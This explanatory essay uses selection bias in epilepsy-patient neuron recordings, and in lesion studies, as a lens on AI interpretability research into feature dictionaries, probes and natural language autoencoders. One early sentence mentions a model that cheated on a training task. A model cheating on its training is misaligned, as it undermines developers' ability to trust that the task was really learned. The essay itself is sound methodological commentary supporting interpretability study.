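# What AI interpretability can learn from brain research that sees single neurons only in patients

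## What does it mean to see inside a system only when it breaks?

Neuroscientists can rarely record the firing of single neurons in living people unless those people need brain surgery for another reason. The method requires a wire inside the brain, very close to the cell, and surgeons do not open a healthy person's skull to place one. Researchers have therefore asked surgical patients to take part for about seventy years. According to The Transmitter's *Tracking single neurons in the human brain reveals new insight into language*, the neurosurgeons Arthur Ward and Louis Thomas made the first such recording in an awake human when they inserted a glass micropipette into a patient's cortex during epilepsy surgery. People with Parkinson's disease, brain tumours or paralysis have taken part since, but most patients have epilepsy that drugs do not control.

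For these patients, surgeons may be able to remove the tissue where the seizures start, if they can find it. Davis, Kana and Szaflarski (2025) describe the search in *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy*. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the brain, staff wean the patient off medication, and then they wait for seizures. Researchers run their studies during this wait. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, a study from the University of Bonn, the electrodes are hollow rods 1.25 millimetres thick with large contacts for the clinicians. The team threads eight recording wires through each rod, each 40 micrometres across, to pick up individual cells. The medical team chooses each rod's position based on where it suspects the seizures begin. The patient's illness therefore determines both who takes part in the research and which parts of the brain researchers can record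 from.

Recording single neurons in patients is slow work. Florian Mormann, who leads a group at Bonn, recruited 110 participants in 14 years, all with intractable epilepsy, according to The Transmitter's *Single-neuron recordings are helping to unravel complexities of human cognition*. About ten a year give the group reliable recordings, and Mormann expects the number may fall as non-invasive ways of examining epilepsy improve. Animals are only a partial substitute, because "concept cells", which respond to a particular person or thing whether the patient sees a picture or hears the name, have been hard to find in monkeys.

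AI interpretability researchers have a similar-looking task, which is to explain what a large network does from the activity inside it. Some of their work also begins with something going wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a new interpretability tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The announcement's opening examples included a model that had cheated on a training task and one that answered English questions in other languages. A few examples in one announcement are thin evidence about a whole field, but they make the comparison with epilepsy patients worth pursuing.

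### What there is to see inside a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them. It then uses the last layer's output to compute which token is likely to come next. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, which change with the input. The numbers that determine how each layer does its recalculation are the model's weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. "Internals" here means both activations and weights. Very loosely, the weights correspond to a brain's wiring and the activations to its firing.

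Anyone with a copy of the model can print all of these numbers, but the numbers alone don't explain how it works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this predicament as having access to every formal property of a system but incomplete scientific knowledge of it. Researchers have built several kinds of tools to close that gap.

A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Single numbers in the list rarely line up with single concepts, so researchers look for combinations, often with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the sum x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, b is a constant, the d's are the dictionary's patterns and nearly all the f's are zero. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025)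 trained such dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. The dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million entries, with a target of 10 to 150 in use at once. Training produces one possible dictionary among many, a limitation that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls the method essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use to decode brain scans. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Hu and colleagues cite models that encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require.

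*Ablation* means switching off or replacing part of a model to see what changes. It is like a brain lesion, except that the researcher can undo it. If the behaviour changes, the part mattered, but the researcher still has to work out what it was doing.

In *steering*, researchers add a pattern to the activations and watch the output. Google DeepMind's public announcement of the Gemma dictionaries, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives an example. The model's stock reply is that it has no feelings or personal preferences, but when researchers turn up a set of "pirate" features, it talks about plundering for treasure instead.

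The newest of these tools is the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, which describes an activation in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two more copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a short text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the squared rebuilding error to the variance of the activations. It would be 0 for guessing the average activation every time and 1 for a perfect rebuild, and the paper's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and the texts do contain invented details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the input. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and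 tries to confirm them by other methods.

### Systems, moments and parts

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the cases researchers study and the cases their conclusions are meant to cover. Someone who learned about cars only from those a tow truck brought in could understand clutches very well and still have no idea how often they fail, and studying a thousand more towed cars would not help. Whether a sample is biased depends on the conclusion, so nineteen epilepsy patients may be a good sample for a claim about epilepsy patients.

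Selection can enter at three points, and it helps to keep them separate because a researcher may be free to choose at one and have no choice at another.

One filter determines which *systems*, whether brains or models, anyone examines at all. Mormann's 110 participants all had epilepsy that drugs could not control. The dictionaries of McDougall and colleagues cover every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google publishes those weights, so anyone can use the dictionaries to study the models. Outside researchers cannot do the same with Claude, because Anthropic does not publish its weights. This filter would favour small, open models even if none of them ever misbehaved, so a sample of models can be biased in ways other than towards failures.

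Neuroscientists also record only at certain moments, during a hospital stay when the patient's medication has been withdrawn. Qasim (2023), in *The human brain*, recalls a patient doing her third experiment of the day while she waited for seizures. Her jaws ached from a tight head wrap, and she wished she could get up and walk to the bathroom. Researchers can discard the stretches of a recording that show epileptic activity, but the rest still comes from a patient in these conditions.

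In AI, an early training version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over five transcripts of such replies. Its descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model produced any of it, and they helped the team trace the problem to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. This worked very well for diagnosing the fault. But because all five transcripts contain a switch, they cannot be used on their own to estimate how often the same early references to Russian appear in conversations that stay in English.

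The remaining filter determines which *parts* of the brain are recorded. Davis and colleagues note that most electrodes end up in limbic and frontal regions because most of these patients have suspected temporal or frontal lobe epilepsy. In *Human neuronal firing varies with the frequency of local field potential oscillations*, for example, Jourahmad, Mathura and colleagues (2026) analysed 357 neurons from 19 patients. Of these, 147 were in the hippocampus, 100 in the anterior cingulate cortex, 70 in the entorhinal cortex and 40 in two other regions, with none in the visual cortex. They list this restriction as a limitation, along with the possibility that epilepsy or its treatment affected the neurons they recorded.

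An NLA has a similar restriction because it reads only one layer, somewhere past the middle of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to study how Claude Opus 4.6 plans a rhyme. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the second line had begun. The team edited the description to replace the rabbit with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. One explanation they offer for the failures is that the plan matters more at a layer the NLA does not read.

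In principle, a single unrecorded part can matter a great deal. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes a toy network of four units in which the experimenter never records the fourth. The recordings of the other three are compatible with values from 0 to 1.13 bits on a measure of how integrated the network is, which is most of the possible range. No amount of further recording from the same three units can determine the value.

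### Forced samples and chosen ones

Neuroscientists have to accept all three filters because they follow from the patient's treatment, but someone who has a model's weights does not. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, describes this contrast in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Olah writes that researchers can record every neuron's response in an artificial network to as many inputs as they like, and return later to the same neurons, unchanged. Colleagues elsewhere can study the identical network. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it because the patient goes home.

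With the weights, researchers can also rerun a failure with one detail changed, which neurologists cannot do with a patient's seizure. In the transcript where Claude switched to Russian, the user had mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

If interpretability researchers do study mostly failures (outputs or actions that the developer or user counts as wrong), they do so either by choice or because of cost, privacy and limited access, not because seeing inside the system requires surgery.

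Storing and interpreting activations is a more serious constraint than Olah's list might suggest, even though the model computes them anyway. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would yield some five million tokens of description from one layer alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer than that impractical, so they read only sections of long transcripts. Somebody has to choose those sections, and the natural choice is the stretch where the model did something odd. Dictionaries of features also take a lot of resources to make. Google DeepMind put the storage behind its Gemma set at about 110 petabytes, a figure quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Probes take far fewer resources, so anyone who wants to track a single property has less excuse for not doing so across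 many unremarkable conversations.

Privacy matters because a model's everyday use consists largely of other people's conversations. When Anthropic wanted to compare its safety tests with real use of Claude, it took conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data. That rule is sensible, but it leaves everyone who did not agree out of the sample of ordinary use. Access matters too. An academic with an open model can record whatever they like from it but may have no record of how the public uses it. The developer of a closed model has both the weights and the user traffic, so it is much better placed to draw a fair sample than anyone outside.

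Money or permission can loosen each of these constraints, but neither would let a neuroscientist record single neurons inside a healthy volunteer's skull. Does research on the internals of AI models still lean towards failures, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and incidents that developers investigate afterwards? If so, how much does that distort our picture of how models work?

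## What did recordings from epilepsy patients get right and wrong about healthy brains?

Neuroscientists have had decades to find out where recording single human neurons only in patients misleads them, but their record of doing so is patchy. According to *Relation between functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and single neuron*, whether findings from people with intractable epilepsy generalise to anyone else "is unknown". Researchers have no healthy volunteers to record from, so they have to check indirectly, by comparing diseased tissue with less diseased tissue, or patients with healthy people on what a scanner can measure. Some claims have held up very well in these comparisons.

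### Who gets electrodes, and where

About 65 million people have epilepsy, and drugs fail in roughly 30% of them, according to *A Platform for Cognitive Monitoring of Neurosurgical Patients During Hospitalization*. Far fewer get electrodes, which surgeons implant when an operation might help and when scans and scalp recordings have failed to show where the seizures start. These patients' epilepsy is therefore hard to locate as well as hard to treat. If imaging keeps improving, the patients whose seizures are easier to locate will presumably stop needing electrodes first, leaving a smaller and less typical group. Researchers also screen out patients with substantial cognitive deficits, as Davis and colleagues note. This brings the group's test scores closer to those of healthy people, but the remaining patients still have epilepsy.

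Even in these patients, depth electrodes sample at most 1% of the brain, according to *The Human Intracerebral EEG Platform* (2026). Doctors place the electrodes where they suspect the seizures start, which often includes the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of each temporal lobe that contains the hippocampus and the amygdala. Human single-neuron research has therefore revealed much more about memory and recognition, which depend on this region, than about the early stages of vision, for example. The recordings are also weak evidence about where a function is absent. If a team finds a new type of cell in the hippocampus but has no electrodes in most of the cortex, it has learned almost nothing about whether other regions contain such cells.

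### Sick tissue

A group led from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, had enough patients to check whether it matters if a neuron sits in the tissue where seizures start. In *Single-neuron correlate of epilepsy-related cognitive deficits in visual recognition memory*, Lee, Beam and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,973 neurons from the hippocampus and amygdala of 62 patients. In 37 patients, the seizures began in the medial temporal lobe: on the left in 12, on the right in 17 and on both sides in 8. The team counted a neuron as inside the seizure zone if seizures started in the medial temporal lobe on that neuron's side of the brain. About 35% of the neurons met this definition.

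The patients looked at 100 pictures. After a break they saw 50 of them again, mixed with 50 new ones, and said for each whether they had seen it before and how sure they were. The researchers then looked for two main types of neuron. They found 159 "memory-selective" cells, which fired differently for old and new pictures, and 366 "visually selective" cells, which fired differently depending on what the picture showed, such as an animal or a vehicle.

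The visually selective cells were about equally selective inside and outside the seizure zone, but memory cells inside a right-sided zone distinguished old from new pictures less sharply than those outside it (p = 0.0024). The researchers found no such difference on the left (p = 0.77). Outside the zone, memory cells fired more strongly for their preferred kind of picture when the patient was confident, at 1.57 times their average rate. Inside the zone, they fired at 1.31 times their average rate, and confidence made no detectable difference.

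This makes it hard to apply a standard discount to patient data, because the same diseased tissue gave normal-looking results for one type of cell and impaired results for another. Whether a problem is visible also depends on what the researcher measures. Memory cells made up 7.8% of neurons outside the zone and 8.5% inside, so counting them would not have revealed the impairment. Patients' overall accuracy would not have revealed it either, because it did not differ with the side of the seizures. The behavioural difference appeared only in the pattern of confidence ratings, which suggested that patients with right-sided seizures relied less on recollecting the picture.

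Lee and colleagues measured the effect of being in the seizure zone, not the effect of having epilepsy. Their "outside" neurons came from the other side of the same patients' brains or from patients whose seizures started elsewhere. The other side may not be healthy. *Bilateral cornu ammonis 3–dominant mechanism of visual working memory impairment* (2026) compared 103 people who had right temporal lobe epilepsy with 36 healthy people. Patients with scarring in the right hippocampus had lost volume in one hippocampal subregion on both sides of the brain, and the loss on the supposedly unaffected side was associated with poorer visual working memory. If some of Lee and colleagues' comparison cells were also impaired, their study understates epilepsy's effect on memory cells.

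### Drugs and rearranged brains

Medication is a different kind of problem, because these patients have no normal state to record. They are either taking their drugs or have had them withdrawn by doctors to make seizures more likely. The withdrawal is not always complete. The patients in *Scalp spindles are associated with widespread intracranial activity with unexpectedly low synchrony* were still taking all or part of their usual dose. A study that pools patients may therefore average over several drugs at several stages of withdrawal. Giving the same drugs to healthy volunteers would help isolate their effects on behaviour or on a brain scan, but not on single neurons.

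A brain that has had seizures for years may also have reorganised itself. The clearest numbers are for language, because researchers can roughly locate it with a scanner in healthy people as well as patients. *Language dominance in neurologically normal and epilepsy subjects* (Springer, 1999) compared 100 healthy people with 50 epilepsy patients, all right-handed. Each person did one task that involved the meaning of words and another that involved only telling sounds apart. The difference in brain activity between the two tasks showed which hemisphere did more of the language processing.

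| Language dominance | Healthy people (100) | Epilepsy patients (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Left hemisphere | 94% | 78% |
| Roughly symmetric | 6% | 16% |
| Right hemisphere | 0% | 6% |

From the patients alone, researchers would have correctly concluded that language usually depends more on the left hemisphere. But they would have put the exceptions at 22%, instead of the 6% found in healthy people, and described a right-dominant group that did not appear among the healthy people. Atypical dominance was associated with brain injury at an earlier age. This fits the idea that a young brain develops language around the damage, but an association in 50 patients cannot establish it.

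The size of the error depends on how dominance is defined and who is in the comparison group. *Application value of resting-state fMRI in preoperative lateralization of language areas* (2026) reports "non-classical" dominance in 25 of 36 patients whose seizures began on the left, against 20 of 45 healthy people. Its definition is much looser than Springer's, since it counts nearly half of healthy people as non-classical. All the healthy people were right-handed, but seven of the patients were not. When the comparison included only right-handed patients, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.052), although the proportions barely changed. Springer had avoided this problem by recruiting right-handers for both groups.

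Doctors can check which hemisphere is dominant for language in each patient. *Stimulus-driven and behavior-driving activity along the cortical auditory hierarchy* (Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 47 of its 49 patients from the Wada test, in which doctors briefly anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time. Language was left-dominant in 42, right-dominant in two and bilateral in three. Most functions that neuroscientists study have no such test, so an unusual arrangement can go unnoticed.

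### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best-known result from these patients is also one of the hardest to attribute to disease. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had chosen the electrode sites solely for clinical reasons. Each morning session began with about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. The team quickly identified which pictures had made any cell respond, then showed three to eight different views of the person, landmark, animal or object in each of those pictures.

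The researchers recorded 993 "units", meaning signals that software attributes to one neuron (343 of them) or to a few neurons it cannot separate (650). Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture. To count as a response, a unit's activity had to exceed its resting average by five standard deviations, a demanding threshold. Fifty-one units each separated pictures of one person or thing from all the other pictures better than they separated 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures.

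One neuron in a patient's left hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her printed name, but not to other images of Catwoman. A third recording, probably from several neurons, showed responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which fits the patient's belief that both buildings were the Opera House.

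Epilepsy could easily weaken such responses or add noise to them, but it is much harder to see how it could create a response that links a person's face with a sketch of them, their costume and their written name. Eight unusual patients are therefore enough to support the claim that such cells exist. We can't use them to estimate reliably how common the cells are, because the 51 units came from a few structures in a few people, and the researchers tested only pictured subjects that had already produced a response, plus some unrelated pictures.

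Each cell probably responds to several things, most of which the patient was never shown. Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly rejected the popular claim that there is one neuron for each person you know, which goes well beyond what they found. One of their reasons was that they had only about half an hour per session and fewer than a hundred pictures, a tiny fraction of what a person can recognise. If each cell responded to exactly one thing, they would have been extremely unlikely to find that thing so often. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object.

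Later work supports the finding but isn't decisive. The Transmitter reports that Mormann's group at Bonn has found neurons that respond to a particular smell and also to the words and images that go with it. This extends the idea beyond vision, but these patients also had epilepsy. Lee and colleagues found that visually selective cells, a group in which they include concept cells, remained selective inside the seizure zone. That is reassuring, but they sorted cells by broad categories such as animals or food and did not test for responses to individuals.

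Evidence from healthy brains comes from monkeys. Booth and Rolls (1998) left ten plastic objects in macaques' home cages and later recorded from the temporal visual cortex while the animals saw four views of each object. A small subset of neurons responded to every view of one or more objects. So a brain without epilepsy does contain cells that respond to a familiar object from any angle. However, these cells were not in the hippocampus, and recognising an object from different angles requires much less than connecting a face with a written name.

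The full phenomenon has been hard to find in monkeys, and Mormann thinks neuroscientists tend to ignore striking differences between humans and animals. Mormann may be right, but these comparisons are between epilepsy patients and healthy monkeys, so illness could also explain a difference between them. Illness is a less plausible explanation for a result that appears in both. For example, The Transmitter describes a study in which the hippocampal neurons of 17 patients came to encode the order in which pictures appeared, much as the same region does in macaques and rodents.

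### Penfield's map

Research on healthy people appears to have corrected the motor map that came from patients, though the history is more complicated. Beginning in the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and colleagues applied small electric currents to the exposed brains of surgical patients and noted which part of the body moved. They concentrated on the motor cortex, a strip of tissue running down each side of the brain. Their results became the textbook "homunculus", a distorted human figure stretched along the strip in one continuous sequence, with its feet at the top and its face towards the bottom.

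Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, re-examined motor cortex with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Most scanning studies examine many people briefly, but this one scanned seven healthy adults for hours at rest to see which patches of cortex rise and fall in activity together. Two of the seven also performed 25 different movements during 244 minutes of scanning each.

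Penfield was right about the three main areas and their order: foot, hand, mouth. Moving the foot or hand activated the area where his map placed it. But the map of the body is not continuous, as he had drawn it. Between and below these areas lie three regions that he had filled with the rest of the body. They are strongly connected to one another and to a network involved in planning and controlling action. Tensing the abdomen or raising an eyebrow activated several of them together. In a task with separate planning and movement phases, they were more active during planning, unlike the foot and hand areas. Sadiq and Waugh (2026), in *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, have since found them 3.4 times as active in healthy adults during the cue to move as during the movement.

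Gordon and colleagues also revised the layout within each main area. Penfield's figure runs in a line, so each body part should have one peak of activity along the strip. They found two peaks for almost every movement. Shoulder movements, for instance, produced one peak above the hand's and one below it. This suggests three sets of concentric rings, centred on the fingers, the toes and the tongue. Around the fingers, the wrist, elbow and shoulder are successively further out.

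The evidence suggests that the old map's errors came mainly from incomplete records and the limits of stimulation, rather than from the patients' illnesses. Penfield's team got movements from only about half the sites they stimulated, and surgeons of the period did not document the sites where nothing moved. When Gordon and colleagues re-examined a recent, better-documented set of stimulations in patients, they found an area where no stimulation had produced movement. It matched the middle one of their three new regions. The currents that surgeons consider safe may be too weak to produce movement there.

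The surgical reports also hinted that the region does more than send commands to muscles. Some patients felt an urge to move while knowing that they were still, and others moved and denied it. Penfield also averaged results from different people whose maps overlapped heavily, and he later described the famous drawing as "a cartoon of representation in which scientific accuracy is impossible". Textbooks have mostly reproduced the drawing without that warning.

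Studying healthy people was not enough by itself either. The three regions are visible in averages from existing brain-scan collections, including one group of about 4,000 people, but they are clear only with a strict threshold and to someone who already knows to look for them. They are much more obvious in one person scanned for many hours. After finding them that way, Gordon and colleagues also found the pattern in an 11-month-old infant but not in a newborn, and found probable equivalents in macaques.

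The distortions in the map came mostly from a habit of recording only the stimulations that worked, along with a blurry average and a limited instrument. Interpretability researchers could repeat the first mistake even with no failures in their sample. If they steer a model with a thousand features and report only the ones that visibly changed its output, their map will have gaps that readers won't notice.

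### How researchers correct for the sample

The simplest correction is to discard suspect data. Nourski and colleagues dropped recording sites in the seizure focus and ran experiments at least three hours after a patient's last seizure. *Physiological and pathological high-frequency oscillations have distinct sleep-homeostatic properties* applied a stricter rule, counting a recording channel as physiological only if it lay outside the seizure zone, in tissue that looked normal on a scan, and showed no abnormal discharges during the patient's whole stay, usually two to three weeks. Discharges between seizures are worth screening for because they significantly changed the activity of 50 of 728 neurons in *Extent of Single-Neuron Activity Modulation by Hippocampal Interictal Discharges* (Reed, Mosher and colleagues, 2020).

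How much data remains after exclusions depends on the selection rules. Helfrich (2022) writes that most electrode contacts record healthy tissue, and Davis and colleagues say much the same. Yet *Region-specific complexity of the intracranial EEG in the sleeping human brain* reports that only about 20% of contacts passed one strict selection. These claims are compatible, because a contact can lie well outside the seizure zone and still pick up the occasional discharge, but they give very different impressions of how normal these recordings are.

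That strict selection produced the closest the field has to a record of normal electrical activity inside the human brain. *Atlas of the normal intracranial electroencephalogram* (Frauscher, von Ellenrieder and colleagues, 2018) pools one-minute recordings from awake, resting patients at three hospitals, with 1,785 channels from 106 patients across 38 brain regions. It identifies the dominant rhythms in each region, so a doctor or researcher can check whether a new recording looks unusual. The number of contacts per region ranges from 6 to 178. The atlas offers no baseline for single neurons because it describes the summed activity of many cells.

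All 106 people in this atlas of the normal brain had epilepsy. Usually that may not matter much, but the atlas also reports a very slow rhythm in the hippocampus, about one cycle per second, in people who were awake, and it is unclear whether this is normal. *Normative brain mapping of interictal intracranial EEG to localize epileptogenic tissue*, which describes another map of this kind, also reports strong slow activity there, but this is weaker evidence because that map came from epilepsy patients too. More data from such patients will not settle the question. A successor project has added hospitals in several countries, but according to *Multiscale intracranial EEG dynamics across sleep–wake states*, its recordings also come from people with drug-resistant epilepsy.

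Discarding contaminated electrodes does not ensure that the remaining ones record from healthy tissue. *Gray matter abnormalities and memory impairment in left mesial temporal lobe epilepsy* (2025) describes epilepsy as a network disease whose structural effects can reach the whole brain, including the hemisphere opposite the seizures. Other researchers have found reduced metabolism far from the seizure source. An electrode contact may pass every test and still record from tissue that has been connected to an epileptic hippocampus for twenty years. In *Neural interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning* (2024), Combrisson, Basanisi and colleagues excluded contaminated electrodes in 16 patients and interpreted the remaining data as if it came from healthy people, but acknowledged that the results still needed to be replicated in healthy people.

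A second correction is to check recordings against what is already known. *Scalp spindles* studied sleep spindles, short bursts of rhythmic activity that electrodes on the scalp can also detect. The patients had spindles about as often as healthy people do, which made the researchers confident that they were studying normal sleep. This check is sensible, but it covers only what scalp electrodes can detect. There is no healthy comparison for the paper's new result, that spindles are poorly synchronised across sites inside the brain.

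Recordings from patients sometimes disagree with those from healthy people, and it is hard to know why. In *Normative brain mapping using scalp EEG and potential clinical application*, Janiukstyte, Owen and colleagues (2023) mapped brain rhythms from the scalps of 17 healthy people and compared the result with maps from magnetic sensors outside the head and from electrodes inside patients' brains. Nearly all the correlations were positive, but for the fastest rhythms the scalp map correlated at 0.27 with the magnetic map and at −0.42 with the one from inside the brain. Epilepsy could explain the mismatch, but the scalp map may instead be inaccurate, because the skull weakens fast activity and scalp muscles produce similar signals.

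The remaining option is to compare patients who have different things wrong with them. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* proposes doing this within epilepsy, by comparing memory-related cells in people whose seizures start in the temporal lobe with those in people whose seizures start elsewhere. Lee and colleagues' study partly does this. Comparing different illnesses is better still, because they are unlikely to distort a result in the same way. Gordon and colleagues could cite recordings from people with brain-computer implants, which showed that cells near one of the new motor regions responded to movements of the whole body. They could also cite a person who had kept the pattern, along with normal movement, after severe strokes around birth.

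It is hard to find recordings from the same part of the brain in patients with and without epilepsy. The other large source of recordings is deep brain stimulation, a treatment mainly for movement disorders. According to *Revisiting the role of computational neuroimaging in the era of integrative neuroscience*, surgeons aim these electrodes at structures deep below the cortex, and researchers typically get at most half an hour to record during the operation. Recordings from epilepsy patients last hours or days and come mostly from other regions. We can learn very little about whether an epilepsy patient's hippocampus is normal from a short recording of a Parkinson's patient's subthalamic nucleus, a common target for deep brain stimulation.

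## What can damage reveal about how an undamaged system works?

Recordings from epilepsy patients are useful despite the illness, but an older method in neuroscience uses damage itself as the evidence. Researchers find someone who has lost part of the brain, work out what that person can no longer do, and conclude that the missing part was necessary for it. The evidence comes from damaged brains but the conclusion is about healthy ones, and Bell and Bultitude (2018) call this an inherent confound in *Methods matter*.

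### From a lost part to a lost ability

The most famous case is that of Henry Molaison, known as H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated H.M.'s severe epilepsy by removing tissue from both medial temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new people or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he could still repeat a short string of digits normally. Over several days he also got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he did not remember having tried it before. Many researchers had thought of memory as one ability spread across the cortex, and this case led to the study of separate memory systems.

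Neuropsychologists call this pattern a dissociation, meaning that damage impairs one ability and spares another. On its own, it is fairly weak evidence for separate systems, because the impaired ability may just be the harder one. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) switched off one unit at a time in a small artificial network that repeats words. The damaged networks tended to make slightly more errors on made-up words than on real ones. That could mean the network handles unfamiliar words separately, or made-up words may just be easier to get wrong.

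A double dissociation largely removes this doubt because it adds a case with the opposite pattern. In 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., a man with damage to the left side of the brain who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but learned lists of words at a normal rate. If learning new things were just harder than repeating digits, K.F. should have lost that ability first. Together, H.M. and K.F. suggest that each ability depends on something the other does not need.

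Even this does not prove that the brain contains two separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites 1993 simulations in which David Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by damaging a network to different degrees, even though the network had no separate modules for the two abilities.

Faults are still worth studying. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik argued that the better the parts of a machine work, the less anyone notices them, and that it may take a fault to reveal that a mechanism exists at all. H.M.'s memory is a good example, because he could learn a movement without remembering the lesson. In a healthy person the two happen together, so there is little to suggest that they depend on different mechanisms.

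Damage can also show that a task fails without a particular brain region, whereas a scan finds regions that are active during the task, some of which may be unnecessary for it. It is harder to infer from damage that each ability has a single location. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* notes that damage outside the hippocampus can also cause amnesia.

### Damage follows the blood vessels

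To generalise from a few patients to everyone else, researchers have to assume that people's brains are organised alike. Springer's comparison of language dominance shows how this assumption can fail. A patient who developed language in the right hemisphere after an early injury could lose much of the left and still talk, but researchers would learn very little from that case about what most people need the left hemisphere for.

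They also have to assume that the location of damage is independent of function. Most lesions in this research come from strokes, which kill tissue supplied by a blocked artery, so neighbouring regions tend to die together. Suppose damage to any part of region A abolishes some ability, and region B plays no role in that ability. If each stroke destroys a different part of A but always the same part of B, that part of B will be more consistently associated with the lost ability than any single part of A.

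Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error could be. They used scans of 581 stroke patients, but because nobody knows the true map of the brain's functions, they invented maps to test against. They chose one point in the brain, assumed that an imaginary ability depended on it, and labelled every patient whose lesion covered that point as impaired. Then they ran the standard analysis, which tests each point in the brain separately, and measured the distance from the chosen point to the centre of the region the analysis identified. They did this for 90,469 points.

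The average displacement was 15.7 millimetres, enough to move a function into a different lobe. The direction of the error followed the branches of the arteries. When the team made whole areas responsible instead of single points, which is more realistic, the average was 15.9 millimetres.

Mah and colleagues also simulated a deficit that could follow damage to either of two areas, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe. The standard analysis wrongly placed the source mainly in the temporal lobe. The choice of areas mattered because researchers disagree about which damage causes visuospatial neglect, a condition in which patients fail to notice one side of space. Some evidence points to the two simulated areas, but one lesion study pointed to the same part of the temporal lobe that the standard analysis had wrongly identified. The simulation showed that the standard method could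 produce that study's result by mistake, but not that it had done so.

Adding more patients does not help, because their arteries are laid out in much the same way. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* argues that repetition entrenches this kind of error. Analysing the pattern of damage across the whole brain at once does help. Mah and colleagues used this method to separate the two areas correctly in their simulation, and *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* also found smaller errors with such methods. However, these methods need hundreds or thousands of patients, and no analysis can separate two regions that every stroke destroys together.

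In *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, a reply to a commentary on the paper, Nachev (2014) argued that the main problem is the complicated structure of lesions rather than the complexity of the brain, and that the standard method would go wrong even if each ability depended on a single spot. Surgical lesions pose a similar problem. Scoville removed H.M.'s amygdala and nearby cortex along with part of his hippocampus, so the case alone could not show which of these his memory had needed.

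### The rest of the brain reacts

Lesion researchers also have to assume that everything outside the damage carries on as before. Neuropsychologists call this assumption "subtractivity", a label usually credited to Eleanor Saffran (1982). Under this assumption, a damaged mind is a normal mind minus a part, with no new machinery added. Alfonso Caramazza defended a similar assumption in the 1980s under the name "transparency". But doctors often cannot test patients until days, weeks or years after an injury, when the brain has had time to adjust.

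Temporarily silencing a region gives the brain no time to reorganise, but it can disrupt behaviour that the brain can produce without that region. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found this in zebra finches, whose courtship song is learned, and reported it in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. A small region called Nif sends signals to HVC, a region essential for song. When the team injected Nif with a drug that silenced its neurons, the birds began singing within about 20 minutes, but their songs were variable and unstructured, like a young bird's first attempts. Five other birds had Nif permanently destroyed, and when they began singing again two days later, their songs were close to normal.

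The temporary silencing alone would have suggested that Nif helps to produce the song. But the researchers also destroyed Nif on one side in other birds while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC fell sharply at first and some of the song was badly degraded, but by the second day the song had recovered. Apparently, HVC can generate the song without Nif once it has adjusted to losing Nif's input. Otchy and colleagues call a region like Nif "permissive" for the behaviour rather than "instructive", which would mean that it supplies information the behaviour needs.

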